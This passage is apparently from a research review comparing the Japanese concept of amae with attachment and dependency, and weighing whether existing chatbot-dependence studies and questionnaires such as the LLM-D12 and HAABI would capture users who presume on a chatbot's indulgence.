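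Komatsu's observations contradict the lay view that secure children show the most amae, although secure children may still show the better kind. Bowlby noticed that some young children cling intensely to their mothers after a long separation. He linked this to adults who make excessive demands and become anxious and angry when those demands go unmet, which sounds much like Doi's bad amae. If Bowlby was right, some of the unsure, demanding people the working definition excludes have a problem that attachment research already covers.

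### Who controls whom

Yamaguchi had a better argument, based on control, for separating amae from dependence. Psychologists distinguish primary control, in which people try to change their surroundings, from secondary control, in which they change their own feelings or interpretations to fit. Someone who cannot change his surroundings directly may get another person to do it for him. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this proxy control, and Yamaguchi thinks amae is a case of it. When Hiroko gets Nobu to fetch her from work, she decides where the car goes even though he drives it.

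On this view, a dependent person instead gives up control. Yamaguchi bases his account of dependence partly on the 1994 American psychiatric manual, which describes people with dependent personality disorder as submissive and clinging, and says they struggle to make everyday decisions without a lot of advice and reassurance. If Hiroko could not decide whether to walk home until Nobu told her, he would be controlling her.

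The contrast is too sharp because Yamaguchi compares successful amae with dependence so severe that psychiatrists treat it as a disorder. Milder dependence looks more like amae. The dependent child in Ainsworth's account seeks help and attention, and if he gets them, he has made an adult do something. Clinging can be an effective way to control people. Hiroko's control over Nobu also lasts only as long as he is willing.

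Still, the argument gives observers something to check: who makes the decisions. Ben directs his chatbot when he tells it to invent an excuse for the forgotten birthday. If he asked it whether to apologise at all and then did whatever it recommended, he would be giving up control. He could do both in one evening, so researchers would have to classify individual requests before classifying people.

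Marshall and colleagues add that dependency, unlike amae, is usually one-sided. Amae-style dependence on a chatbot is also one-sided, which makes it closer to dependency than its name suggests. This counts against the hypothesis that it is a separate harm.

### Comparing the three directly

Vereijken, Riksen-Walraven and Van Lieshout (1997), in *Mother-Infant Relationships in Japan*, measured amae, dependency and attachment security with the Attachment Q-Sort, a set of 90 cards that describe things a young child might do at home. Eight Japanese behavioural scientists described amae by sorting the cards according to how well each fit a child who shows it. The researchers compared the result with Western experts' descriptions of dependency and security, then used all three descriptions to score a sample of Japanese infants.

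In both comparisons, amae and dependency were highly similar, and neither was related to attachment security. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Japanese mothers considered security the most desirable of the three and amae the least.

This supports separating amae from attachment but counts against separating it from dependency. Yamaguchi names the paper as an example of confusing amae with dependence, but the eight experts who described amae were Japanese, and it seems unlikely that they all misunderstood the word. A better objection is that the cards describe behaviour. A boy who asks his mother to put his shoes on looks much the same whether he needs the help or is presuming on her indulgence, and Yamaguchi's definition depends on this difference.

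Researchers disagree about the cards too. Behrens concedes that the cards may miss some behaviour specific to amae, since they were not written for it. Rothbaum and colleagues object that the method puts a Japanese concept into Western terms, and cite a reanalysis by Kojima in which security was related to amae in complicated ways in Japan but not in the United States. Behrens would like a set of cards for amae, so that researchers could compare the three concepts on more equal terms.

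In *Japanese children's amae and mothers' attachment status*, Behrens and Kondo-Ikemura (2011) gave 47 Japanese mothers the Adult Attachment Interview, a roughly hour-long interview about childhood experiences with parents. Coders classify a mother as secure if she talks about these experiences openly and coherently and clearly values close relationships. The mothers then answered a short questionnaire about amae in their six-year-olds.

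Secure and insecure mothers gave broadly similar answers about how often their children showed amae and in what situations. In their own words, though, secure mothers described it as affectionate, while insecure mothers described it as a way of getting something. The children of insecure mothers may really have been more manipulative, or a mother's own history may affect how she sees the same behavior. The researchers relied on the mothers' accounts, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

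The interview is difficult to use in Japan. Behrens notes that interviewers are supposed to press people who say they remember nothing, but some Japanese mothers apologised with a bow, after which the interviewer could hardly ask again. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about counting amae in chat logs, because two users could make the same number of requests for indulgence, in the same situations, and mean quite different things by them.

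### Two weeks of diaries

The 30 Japanese student couples filled in an attachment questionnaire before keeping diaries for two weeks. Marshall used the questionnaire to score each person on attachment anxiety and on avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness and with depending on a partner. Each night the students rated, from 1 to 5, how much amae they had requested, received, noticed and provided in their last conversation of at least ten minutes. They also rated their intimacy, satisfaction and commitment that day, which Marshall combined into a measure of relationship quality.

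People with higher attachment anxiety requested more amae, and people with higher avoidance requested less. Each extra point of attachment anxiety was associated with 1.06 extra points of requested amae among men and 0.38 among women, after Marshall controlled for avoidance and several other characteristics.

Anxious men also rated their relationships more highly, whereas Western studies usually find that anxious people rate theirs lower. Amae seemed to explain part of this. Each extra point of anxiety went with 1.19 extra points of relationship quality, but this fell to 0.92 when Marshall controlled for how much amae the men felt they had received, and to 0.66 when she instead controlled for how much they had provided. Avoidant men rated their relationships lower, but this link shrank from −1.06 to −0.07 when she controlled for amae received. Among women, neither anxiety nor avoidance was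 clearly linked to how they rated their own relationships.

The overlap between amae and insecure attachment was small, although these results seem to support comparing the two. Before any adjustment, the correlation between attachment anxiety and requesting amae was 0.16 for men and −0.05 for women, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Secure men also rated their relationships about as highly as anxious men did.

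Amae still predicted relationship quality after Marshall controlled for attachment, which is some evidence that it has incremental validity. A good mood could have raised a person's ratings of both amae and the relationship on the same night. But mood can't be the whole explanation, because people also rated the relationship more highly when their partner reported requesting more amae, although perhaps both had enjoyed the evening. Marshall regards amae as a way of expressing attachment in Japan, but the two could be closely connected and still distinct.

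The study has serious limits. The participants were about 21 on average, and most had been together for a year or less. They completed only 425 of a possible 840 conversation records. The attachment questionnaire measures insecurity better than security, and the four questions about amae could not separate welcome requests from unwelcome ones. Marshall also tested many combinations of sex, anxiety and avoidance, and the sample included only 30 men, so some of the effects may be due to chance. A diary also cannot show whether amae improved these relationships or whether people ask for more indulgence when a relationship is going well.

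### What each account predicts

Attachment, dependency and amae should differ most in what triggers them and what the person is afraid of losing. Marshall notes that acute threats trigger attachment behaviour, while amae tends to follow milder stress, such as tiredness, or no stress at all. The feelings may also differ. In a 1996 study described by Rothbaum and colleagues, Mizuta and colleagues separated preschoolers from their mothers. When their mothers returned, the Japanese children showed more amae than the American children. The Japanese mothers and children also expressed more sadness and less fear about the separation than the American pairs did.

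Amae and attachment should also differ in how the person regards the other's needs. Hiroko knows she is imposing on Nobu, and asks anyway. Rothbaum and colleagues suggest that researchers in Japan should study how well children judge when to show amae, for example by waiting until the mother is able to respond. Showing amae well therefore requires some attention to the other person. Attachment theory makes no clear prediction here, since Bowlby treated looking after someone as a separate kind of behaviour from attachment.

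The table sets out these predictions. The row on refusal is mostly inference, because none of these researchers tested what people do when someone refuses them.

| | Attachment | Dependency | Amae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fear, pain or separation from a particular person | A task or decision that feels too hard to manage alone | Mild stress, a wish for closeness, or simply wanting something |
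| Feared loss | That particular person | Help, attention or approval, whoever provides it | The other person's indulgence and the closeness it signals |
| Response to refusal | Tries harder to get close, and takes little comfort from a substitute | Looks for someone else who will help | Sulks, or feels lonely and sad |
| Direction of control | Both people act to stay near each other | The other person decides | The person gets the other to act |
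| View of the other's needs | No clear prediction | They matter mainly if they interrupt the help | The person knows the request is an imposition and presumes the other will accept it |

Nora fits the attachment column fairly well, because she is afraid of losing one particular model. Ben is harder to place. He gets his chatbot to do things for him, as in amae, but if it refused he might well switch to a rival product, as a dependent person would turn to someone else. He also may not see his requests as impositions, because he doesn't believe the chatbot has needs. If most users like Ben switch when a chatbot refuses, dependence describes them well enough and the word amae adds little.

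## What is known about attachment and emotional dependence on chatbots

Attachment research may already explain how people come to rely on chatbots, in which case the concept of amae would add little. Attachment research also has more evidence, since researchers have measured emotional dependence and attachment in thousands of chatbot users but apparently have not measured amae in any.

### The attachment explanation

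A chatbot answers at any hour and doesn't lose patience, so someone with high attachment anxiety might start taking their troubles to it, feel better, return more often, and eventually be unable to calm down without it. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, a study of users in mainland China, describes the apps as an "always-present" attachment figure. People who used them more often also reported stronger emotional attachment (β = 0.438, where 0 would mean no relation). But this part of the study surveyed users only once, so the attachment may have come first. The sample also consisted of long-term users, which leaves out people who tried a companion app and lost interest.

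This account fits Nora. Attachment research covers avoidant people as well as anxious ones, so Ben may not be a counterexample, even though he hardly notices when his chatbot is down. An avoidant man might take a family quarrel to a chatbot because he would hate to take it to a friend, yet feel little for the chatbot and be calm without it.

In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates who used ChatGPT regularly and were in romantic relationships. Three described their attachment style as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture. The secure students used ChatGPT as an extra tool for sorting out their thoughts, while the avoidant ones used it partly to keep from opening up to their partners. One participant admitted it might be a "crutch". Seven interviews can't show how common these patterns are, and the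 students chose their own attachment style after a short briefing. None chose the anxious style, so the study can't show whether attachment anxiety leads to problematic use.

Avoidant attachment would explain why Ben goes to a chatbot and why he is calm without it, but not why he expects it to excuse him. An avoidant person could just as well want blunt advice from something that won't pry. In Marshall's diary study, avoidant people asked their partners for less amae. They may ask more of a chatbot because, as one of Lin and Hou's avoidant students said, there is "no worry about saying the wrong thing". But if they don't see a request as an imposition, it isn't clearly amae.

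*Human-AI attachment* (2026), a theoretical paper, also defines attachment to AI as one-sided, calling it a "one-way, non-reciprocal emotional bond". Under this definition, it is normal for an attached user to get no affection back. But a bond can be one-way because the chatbot is unable to return it, even if the user feels strongly obliged to the chatbot. Nora, for example, might feel disloyal if she tried a rival product. The definition does not require users to presume, as Ben does, that they owe the chatbot nothing.

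### The four-week trial

The trial by Fang and colleagues, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the largest experiment on emotional dependence discussed here. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of conversation, for nine conditions in total. The versions were text, a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and a warmer, more expressive voice. Some participants could talk about anything, while others received a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and they exchanged more than 300,000 messages in all.

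The researchers measured four outcomes. Problematic use here means excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. The last column of the table shows the difference in final scores associated with one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more daily time with the chatbot, adjusted for each person's starting score.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference per standard deviation of extra daily use |
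|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

All four differences were statistically significant but small. A tenth of a point is about a seventh of the standard deviation in emotional dependence after the first week. The best predictor of emotional dependence at the end was emotional dependence after that week, with each extra point associated with 0.76 extra points three weeks later.

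Time spent with the chatbot predicted dependence most consistently, but the trial did not randomise it, because participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum. People who were becoming dependent may have used the chatbot more as a result. Time is also a crude sign of dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a heavy reliance on the chatbot for managing distress. The trial also had few heavy users. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with the chatbot and the heaviest user spent under 28 minutes. Nora and Ben could easily spend longer than that in an evening.

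The results for the randomly assigned conditions are harder to interpret. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used the neutral voice ended up 0.07 points less dependent than people who typed, and people who used the expressive voice 0.11 points less. These figures compare people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time. But the voices led people to use it for longer, with an average of 6.16 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.35 for text. Adjusting for time spent, which the treatment changed, can create a difference or hide one. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample, which also weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

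The trial offers limited support for the attachment explanation. Participants filled in an attachment questionnaire at the start, and those with a stronger tendency towards attachment were lonelier at the end (β = 0.11). Fang and colleagues listed the statistically significant links and included none between attachment and emotional dependence, so attachment probably did not clearly predict dependence in their data. This isn't decisive, because most participants' dependence scores were so low that they varied little, and a general tendency to attach is not the same as attachment anxiety.

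Emotional dependence was higher among people who had used companion chatbots before (β = 0.12) and people who trusted the chatbot more (β = 0.13). The researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have increased trust.

Unexpectedly, among people who used the chatbot a lot, dependence rose more steeply for those with impersonal topics than for those who could talk about anything. Fang and colleagues describe a "technology-dependent" pattern, in which people want advice, explanations and ideas, and show little emotion. They suggest that these people may be handing over their decisions and losing confidence in their own judgement. That is closer to what Ainsworth called dependency than to attachment, since it does not involve turning to a particular figure for comfort. The pattern is exploratory, and Fang and colleagues pieced it together from separate associations, so few individuals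 may show all of it.

### How few people account for most emotional use

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. OpenAI calls AI use that involves emotional engagement "affective use". To find it, the researchers wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each instructing a language model to check a conversation for one sign, such as a user seeking support. They ran these on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations.

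The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud. These users spoke mostly English and had been among the feature's top 1,000 users on at least one day. Even in this group, most people showed most of the emotional signs rarely, for example in less than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users for each classifier, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

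These figures don't represent ChatGPT users in general, among whom affective use is probably rarer. The researchers picked heavy voice users because they expected more emotional use among them, and in an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a very small share of them would be a lot of people.

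We can therefore learn little about Nora from an average over all users, and a study that recruits ordinary users may include hardly anyone like her. Phang and colleagues found the same concentration in the trial, where emotional dependence rose significantly among the people who spent the most time with the chatbot.

Nobody knows whether people like Ben are equally rare, because the classifiers did not cover presumed indulgence. They did cover offensive language from users, but the system first checked each conversation for five broad themes, such as loneliness or possible dependence, and applied a more specific classifier only if it found a relevant theme. If Ben swore at the chatbot while it was writing his excuse for the forgotten birthday, and the conversation contained no sign of loneliness or distress, the system might never have checked for swearing. This was a reasonable way to save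 effort, but it meant that the researchers looked for unusual behaviour mainly where they had already found emotional need.

### Attachment anxiety and problematic use

Surveys offer more direct support for the attachment explanation. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study whose participants answered questions about their attachment anxiety, their emotional bond with the AI, and problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut back. They also rated how human AI seemed to them, including whether they thought it was alive. The explanation behind such studies is that anxious people bond more strongly with the chatbot, particularly if it seems human to them, and that this bond makes their use hard to control.

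Some surveys find attachment anxiety, emotional attachment and problematic use together. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on conversational AI, disputes the reading that the anxiety came first, which the word "vulnerable" in the headline suggests. The anxiety may come before the use or develop alongside it, or something the researchers did not measure may cause both. For instance, someone whose partner has just left might worry more about rejection and also spend more evenings with a chatbot.

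Problematic use also has possible explanations that do not involve attachment. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, surveyed 400 undergraduates to test whether loneliness is linked to problematic use through social anxiety and self-control. Socially anxious people are likely to worry about rejection too, so researchers who measure only attachment anxiety could attribute to it an effect of social anxiety.

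Attachment anxiety may matter less than its link with problematic chatbot use suggests. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, anxiously attached people did not use chatbots more often than others or take more comfort from them, though they did find chatbots easier to deal with than people. These results do not contradict the link, because a person can use a chatbot no more than average and still struggle to stop. But comfort is central to the attachment explanation, so anxious people who find a safe haven in a chatbot should get more comfort from it than other people do.

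In *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) developed a scale for attachment to AI itself, using five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. People with higher scores tended to be more anxiously attached, lonelier and more socially anxious, but they also tended to report more positive well-being. This last result is hard to reconcile with the view that attachment to AI is a harm in itself. One possible explanation is that people who feel close to a chatbot benefit from it, even if loneliness led them to it.

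These studies make it likely that people who worry about rejection find chatbots appealing, but they don't show that the worry causes dependence. They also don't settle Ben's case, because worrying about rejection and expecting indulgence are different. Among the Japanese couples in Marshall's study, the two were only weakly related.

### Companionship and well-being

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. Researchers who only ask people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss much of the companionship.

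People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used them just as intensely for other reasons (β = −0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25). The result was similar but weaker when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions (−0.32) or from donated chats (−0.27). This agreement between measures makes the finding more credible, since people describe themselves differently from how they behave.

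Across the survey as a whole, by contrast, more intense use was associated with higher well-being. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* shows that "intensity" covered more than hours of use. Two of its seven questions asked whether people felt out of touch without the chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Nora would say yes to both. The measure therefore includes a mild form of emotional dependence, yet higher scores were still associated with higher well-being. It also includes pride in using chatbots, which could account for some of the connection.

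Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was wider among intense users. Among people with other reasons for using chatbots, well-being rose by about 0.30 for each unit of intensity, while among companionship users it had essentially no relation to intensity. The gap seems to have widened because more intense use went with higher well-being in the other users, not because intense companionship did more damage.

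Companionship users who told the chatbot more about themselves reported lower well-being. Some of the most revealing conversations were about emotional distress or suicidal thoughts, so these users may have disclosed more because they were already unhappy. Neither this result nor the one for intensity held when the researchers identified companionship users by how they described the relationship.

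The survey can't show whether using chatbots for companionship lowered anyone's well-being because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, people who feel worse may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and the researchers found no evidence that this made up for the lack of close relationships. Causation may run both ways. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found positive effects between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

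Zhang and colleagues studied companionship, which is broader than attachment. A person can chat with a fictional prince every night for company and not miss him when the app is down. The study is therefore evidence about people who use chatbots for company, and Nora is only one kind of such user. Ben might not count as one, since he could reasonably describe his chatbot as a tool.

### Whether it is attachment at all

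The review that Dolan reported on, by Impram, Szabo and colleagues, challenges the attachment explanation more directly. If its 12 studies really show neither attachment nor a distinct addiction, then the attachment explanation, the rival to the amae hypothesis, is also unproven.

Most studies measure either the correlation between attachment anxiety and chatbot use or how close users feel to a chatbot. Neither is enough to show that a chatbot is an attachment figure. Anxious people might also snack more, and people can feel close to radio presenters without being attached to them. To show attachment, researchers would need to find that upset users seek out one particular chatbot and that an equally capable substitute does not comfort them as well.

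The case for a distinct addiction has a similar weakness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers adapted many measures of AI dependence from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Other measures cover symptoms such as craving and withdrawal, but may mix emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, a programmer may crave ChatGPT during an outage because her work takes three times as long without it. Still others measure a strong bond but not signs of dependence. Two studies of "AI dependence" can therefore describe quite different people.

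Researchers have not settled on a theory of emotional dependence either. Dagnino and colleagues placed six studies under psychological and emotional dependence. One applied a theory of love and traced dependence to intimacy, passion and commitment. Another treated dependence partly as a behavioural addiction and examined whether it grows when parents and friends ignore someone to use their own phones. Both may be partly right, but their results would be hard to combine into evidence for one condition.

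The review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues covered only twelve studies, which included robots as well as chatbots. People may form a different kind of bond with a robot that shares their living room than with an app they can close. Failing to find proof of attachment in a small and uneven literature also does not show that no attachment exists. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, accept that exchanges with chatbots have some features of close relationships, including frequent and varied conversation and responses that people find supportive. An attachment could develop from those features.

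The doubts apply only to the explanation of Nora's distress. Emotional dependence doesn't require attachment, just as a person can be miserable without cigarettes and feel no bond with them. The comparison between Nora and Ben therefore holds even if nobody becomes attached to a chatbot. But to distinguish amae-style dependence from emotional dependence, researchers should compare amae-style dependence with distress and disruption. A low correlation with a scale of "attachment to AI" would mean little if that scale doesn't measure attachment.

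The evidence on attachment to chatbots can be criticised as correlational, but this doesn't strengthen the amae hypothesis, because there are not yet any correlations for amae towards chatbots. Both ideas need to meet the same standard, which at least one attachment researcher has tried to define. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes that some people have lasting trouble adapting when a particular AI relationship changes or ends. The editorial calls this "AI attachment dysregulation" and says that it is not an established syndrome. To meet the standard, the proposed condition would have to predict lasting distress or disruption beyond what general dependence on AI predicts.

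Nora might be an example, because she is frightened that the company will retire her model. If a newer model comforted her just as well after a week, she would have been emotionally dependent on chatbots but not attached to that one. If it did not, and she was still struggling months later, that would support the attachment explanation, because general dependence cannot easily explain it. Ben's case needs an equivalent observation. His calm during an outage is not enough, because it fits avoidance, ordinary dependency and indifference equally well.

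## What the standard dependence scales ask and what they leave out

Whether a questionnaire would miss Ben depends on the wording of its items. Many of the scales began as questionnaires about romantic partners or smartphones, so their items cover people's worries about partners and phones. The worries about phones rarely included too much forgiveness.

### Scales adapted from love and addiction

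Sirvent-Ruiz et al. (2022) developed the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale to detect unhealthy dependence on another person. They tested it on 762 people: 212 clinical cases of emotional dependence, 272 people with an addiction but no emotional dependence, and 278 members of the general population. The scale has two parts, craving and submission. Craving covers an urgent need for the other person and disturbed feelings. Submission covers adapting to the other person, accommodating them and letting them take control.

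Fang and colleagues used only the craving part in their ChatGPT trial. They reworded it into five items about a chatbot, including "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness" and "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." A study of adolescents, *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, also took only the craving part of a scale about close relationships and replaced the romantic partner with AI.

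The submission items covered who gives way to whom, which the craving items do not. Researchers presumably dropped submission because chatbots seldom order their users about. Ben's chatbot gives way to him, so the submission items might have described his case quite well if someone had reversed them to measure how far the chatbot gives way to the user.

Sirvent-Ruiz et al. consider dependence pathological only if it causes excessive suffering, whether to the dependent person or to people close to them. The five chatbot items cover only the user's own feelings. If Ben's habit hurts anyone, it may well be his sister, and we couldn't tell that from his answers.

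The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (Yu, Chen and Yang, 2024) has 11 items. According to *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026), the scale follows the addiction criteria in DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. People rate whether they think about the chatbot constantly, lose sleep because of it, have tried and failed to cut back, or have deceived their family about how much they use it. Ben could truthfully deny all of that. He might agree that he turns to the chatbot when he feels helpless or anxious, but so would many people who use it sensibly.

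The AI Dependence Scale that Huang and colleagues used with adolescents in 2024 seems to be one of several scales from smartphone research. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* describes a five-item AI Dependence Scale adapted from the Smartphone Addiction Scale, and *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI*, a study of engagement at work, used eight similar items. Most of them are about failing to cut back or feeling anxious without AI. One reads "I rely too much on AI", which leaves the respondent to decide how much is too much, so Ben would agree with it only if he already thought he had a problem.

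Tran and colleagues list four more scales of 6 to 18 items each. They object that such scales usually place different kinds of reliance on a single line from mild to severe, so someone who uses a chatbot to save time can score the same as someone who uses one to cope with loneliness. The opposite mistake is possible at the bottom of the scale, where Ben could score the same as someone who hardly uses chatbots.

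Some newer scales do separate several kinds of reliance. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* used the 22-item AIDep-22, which separately scores emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control. In its example of functional dependence, students say they hand over almost all their academic tasks because AI does them faster and better. Ben also gets the chatbot to do things for him, but when he asks it to blame his sister, his reason is that it will put up with the request, not that it does the job faster or better.

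### Depending on a tool and depending on a companion

The LLM-D12 scale measures dependence on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Six items measure instrumental dependency (reliance on the model for tasks and decisions), and six measure relationship dependency (reliance on it for company). Its developers do not assume that either kind is unhealthy.

Tran and colleagues tested a Spanish version on 386 people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. Using confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers cluster as predicted, they found that two clusters fitted the answers much better than one. The two kinds of dependency correlated at about 0.57, so people who had one tended to have the other, but many did not.

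This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to measure a third kind of dependence, because it shows that a short questionnaire can distinguish two related ones. The model did not fit the data especially well, though. One standard measure of misfit was 0.10, and researchers usually want it below 0.08. Tran and colleagues argue that this measure is too strict for such a small model, and two other measures were acceptable.

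Four of the six instrumental items, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions," are about decisions. They would identify someone who gives up control to the chatbot, which is how Yamaguchi described dependence. They fit Ben less well because he has usually decided what he wants before he opens the app. He would probably agree that he shares private details with it, and perhaps that he turns to it for support with decisions he could make alone, so he would score above the minimum on the LLM-D12. But someone who told the same chatbot the same things and asked for honest criticism could give identical answers.

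*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) reproduces the English form, whose instructions tell people to think of the model they use most often. Ben can honestly say he would be fine without that model, so his low score might mean only that he could easily switch to another.

### Scales for the bond itself

Yang and Oshio (2025) took the two dimensions that psychologists use for adult attachment, anxiety and avoidance, and applied them to AI in the Experiences in Human–AI Relationships Scale. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, used seven of its items in their own research. An example for anxiety is "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me", and one for avoidance is "I prefer to keep distance from the AI." (They describe a rating scale from 1 to 5 but report an average of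 5.37 for anxiety, so one of the two must be a mistake.)

Ben would probably score low on anxiety, because he takes the chatbot's support for granted, and low on avoidance, because he has no particular wish to keep his distance. Attachment researchers usually call this combination secure. A questionnaire designed to find troubled relationships with AI might therefore classify him as one of the healthier users. That could be correct if his amae is the kind Doi called good.

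Chen and colleagues thought that scales adapted from human relationships might miss what is peculiar to bonds with AI, so they started from interviews. They spoke to 52 Chinese users, of whom 35 described their AI as a romantic partner and 17 as a friend. From the interviews they wrote 51 items, and after expert review and statistical tests they kept 20. The result is the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory, or HAABI. It has four factors (groups of items that people tend to answer alike) with five items each:

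- Emotional realism is the sense that the bond and the AI's care are genuine.
- Separation anxiety is distress at losing the AI or being forgotten by it.
- Emotional investment covers confiding in the AI, sharing news with it and comforting it.
- Romantic intimacy includes declarations of love, sexual conversations and fantasies about meeting the AI in real life.

Starting from interviews is a sensible way to find what older theories leave out, but the findings depend on whom the researchers interview. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone who used AI only as an instrument from the interviews. They then surveyed 673 people and based the four factors on the 474 who called their AI a confidant, friend, partner or family member. The other 199, who called it a tool or an assistant, served as a comparison group. Ben would probably have been in that group, so answers like his did not affect what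 the HAABI measures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI only as an instrument may score near the bottom.

### Sorting the items

The table sorts the 48 items from four scales by what they seem to measure. Some items could go in more than one row, and another reader might move a few.

| What the items measure | Affective Dependence Scale (craving, adapted) | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | LLM-D12 | HAABI |
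|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at absence or loss | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Craving or loss of control | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Neglect of other things | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort or company received | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Belief that the bond or the AI's care is real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Care for the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Presumption that the AI will accept anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 at a stretch |
| Belief that the user owes nothing back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
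| Something else | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Of the 48 items, 18 are about distress or craving. The smartphone-based items would mostly add to the same two rows. The "something else" row is mainly about relying on the chatbot for decisions, sharing personal news, and romance.

There are also few items on care for the AI, which is a sign of role-taking. The only two come from the HAABI, and both are about comforting an AI that seems upset. One is translated as "try to comfort it", but the Chinese original is stronger and closer to humouring someone who is sulking, as a parent humours a child. In Japanese this is amayakasu (indulging someone), so the HAABI has a clearer item for people who indulge their chatbot than for people who expect it to indulge them.

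The two rows that matter most for amae-style dependence are almost empty, which supports the view that the scales would miss it. But researchers might have had good reasons to leave such items out. Most people probably think they owe nothing to a piece of software, and an item that nearly everyone agrees with does not distinguish respondents. An item on whether the chatbot accepts whatever the user asks has a similar problem, because a user who agrees may be describing the product accurately.

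### How close the nearest items come

A user could agree with the LLM-D12 item "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" without expecting indulgence. Some might read such items as measures of amae because people presume on their companions, but people also apologise to companions and try not to bore them. A user who took the idea of companionship seriously might feel that he ought to be polite, and would then presume less than Ben does.

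Another LLM-D12 item states that the person uses the model solely as a tool, does not express feelings to it, and does not expect it to understand them. Researchers score it in reverse, so agreeing lowers the person's relationship dependency score. Ben cannot answer it properly because he thinks of the chatbot as a tool but tells it how angry he is with his sister and expects it to see his point of view. In the Spanish study, this item had the lowest loading of the twelve, at 0.48 (a loading shows how closely an item follows the rest of its group, and 1 is the maximum). Perhaps other people found it hard to answer too, though reverse-scored items often perform badly for reasons unrelated to their content.

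The HAABI items about the AI's care are closer to amae. One is "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me", and another concerns whether the AI wants to understand the user. Yamaguchi thought people can presume on someone because that person is well disposed towards them, so these items measure the usual grounds for amae but not amae itself. A woman can be sure her brother loves her and still expect him to object if she asks him to lie for her. Someone can also presume without believing in any goodwill, as the woman with the letter to her lover did with her translator. Ben may expect his chatbot to give way just because it always has.

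The final HAABI leaves out an even closer item, "I hope the AI could proactively contact or show concern for me." Thirteen of the 52 interviewees had talked about expecting this kind of emotional initiative. Only three had talked about wanting to comfort an upset AI, yet that wish did produce a final item. Chen and colleagues removed items that fitted no factor well, overlapped with several factors, or made little theoretical sense. The wish to receive care may have been too common among these users to belong to any single factor.

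Doi might have recognised this item as amae, since it expresses a wish to receive love without asking for it. But the item does not meet the working definition, because hoping for concern is different from presuming one will get it. Wanting a message from an app that sends messages is also not obviously out of place. Yang and Oshio's item about wanting intimacy and commitment has the same limitation. A person who often wants such declarations is probably unsure of the AI, which brings them closer to Doi's bad amae.

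The HAABI item that comes closest to measuring amae is "When the AI fails to understand me, it makes me angry or upset." Such anger suggests that the person felt entitled to something and did not get it. Chen and colleagues count the item as separation anxiety because answers to it went together with answers to the items about losing the AI. It fits there only moderately well, as the scale's four factors together explain about 30% of the variation in answers to it.

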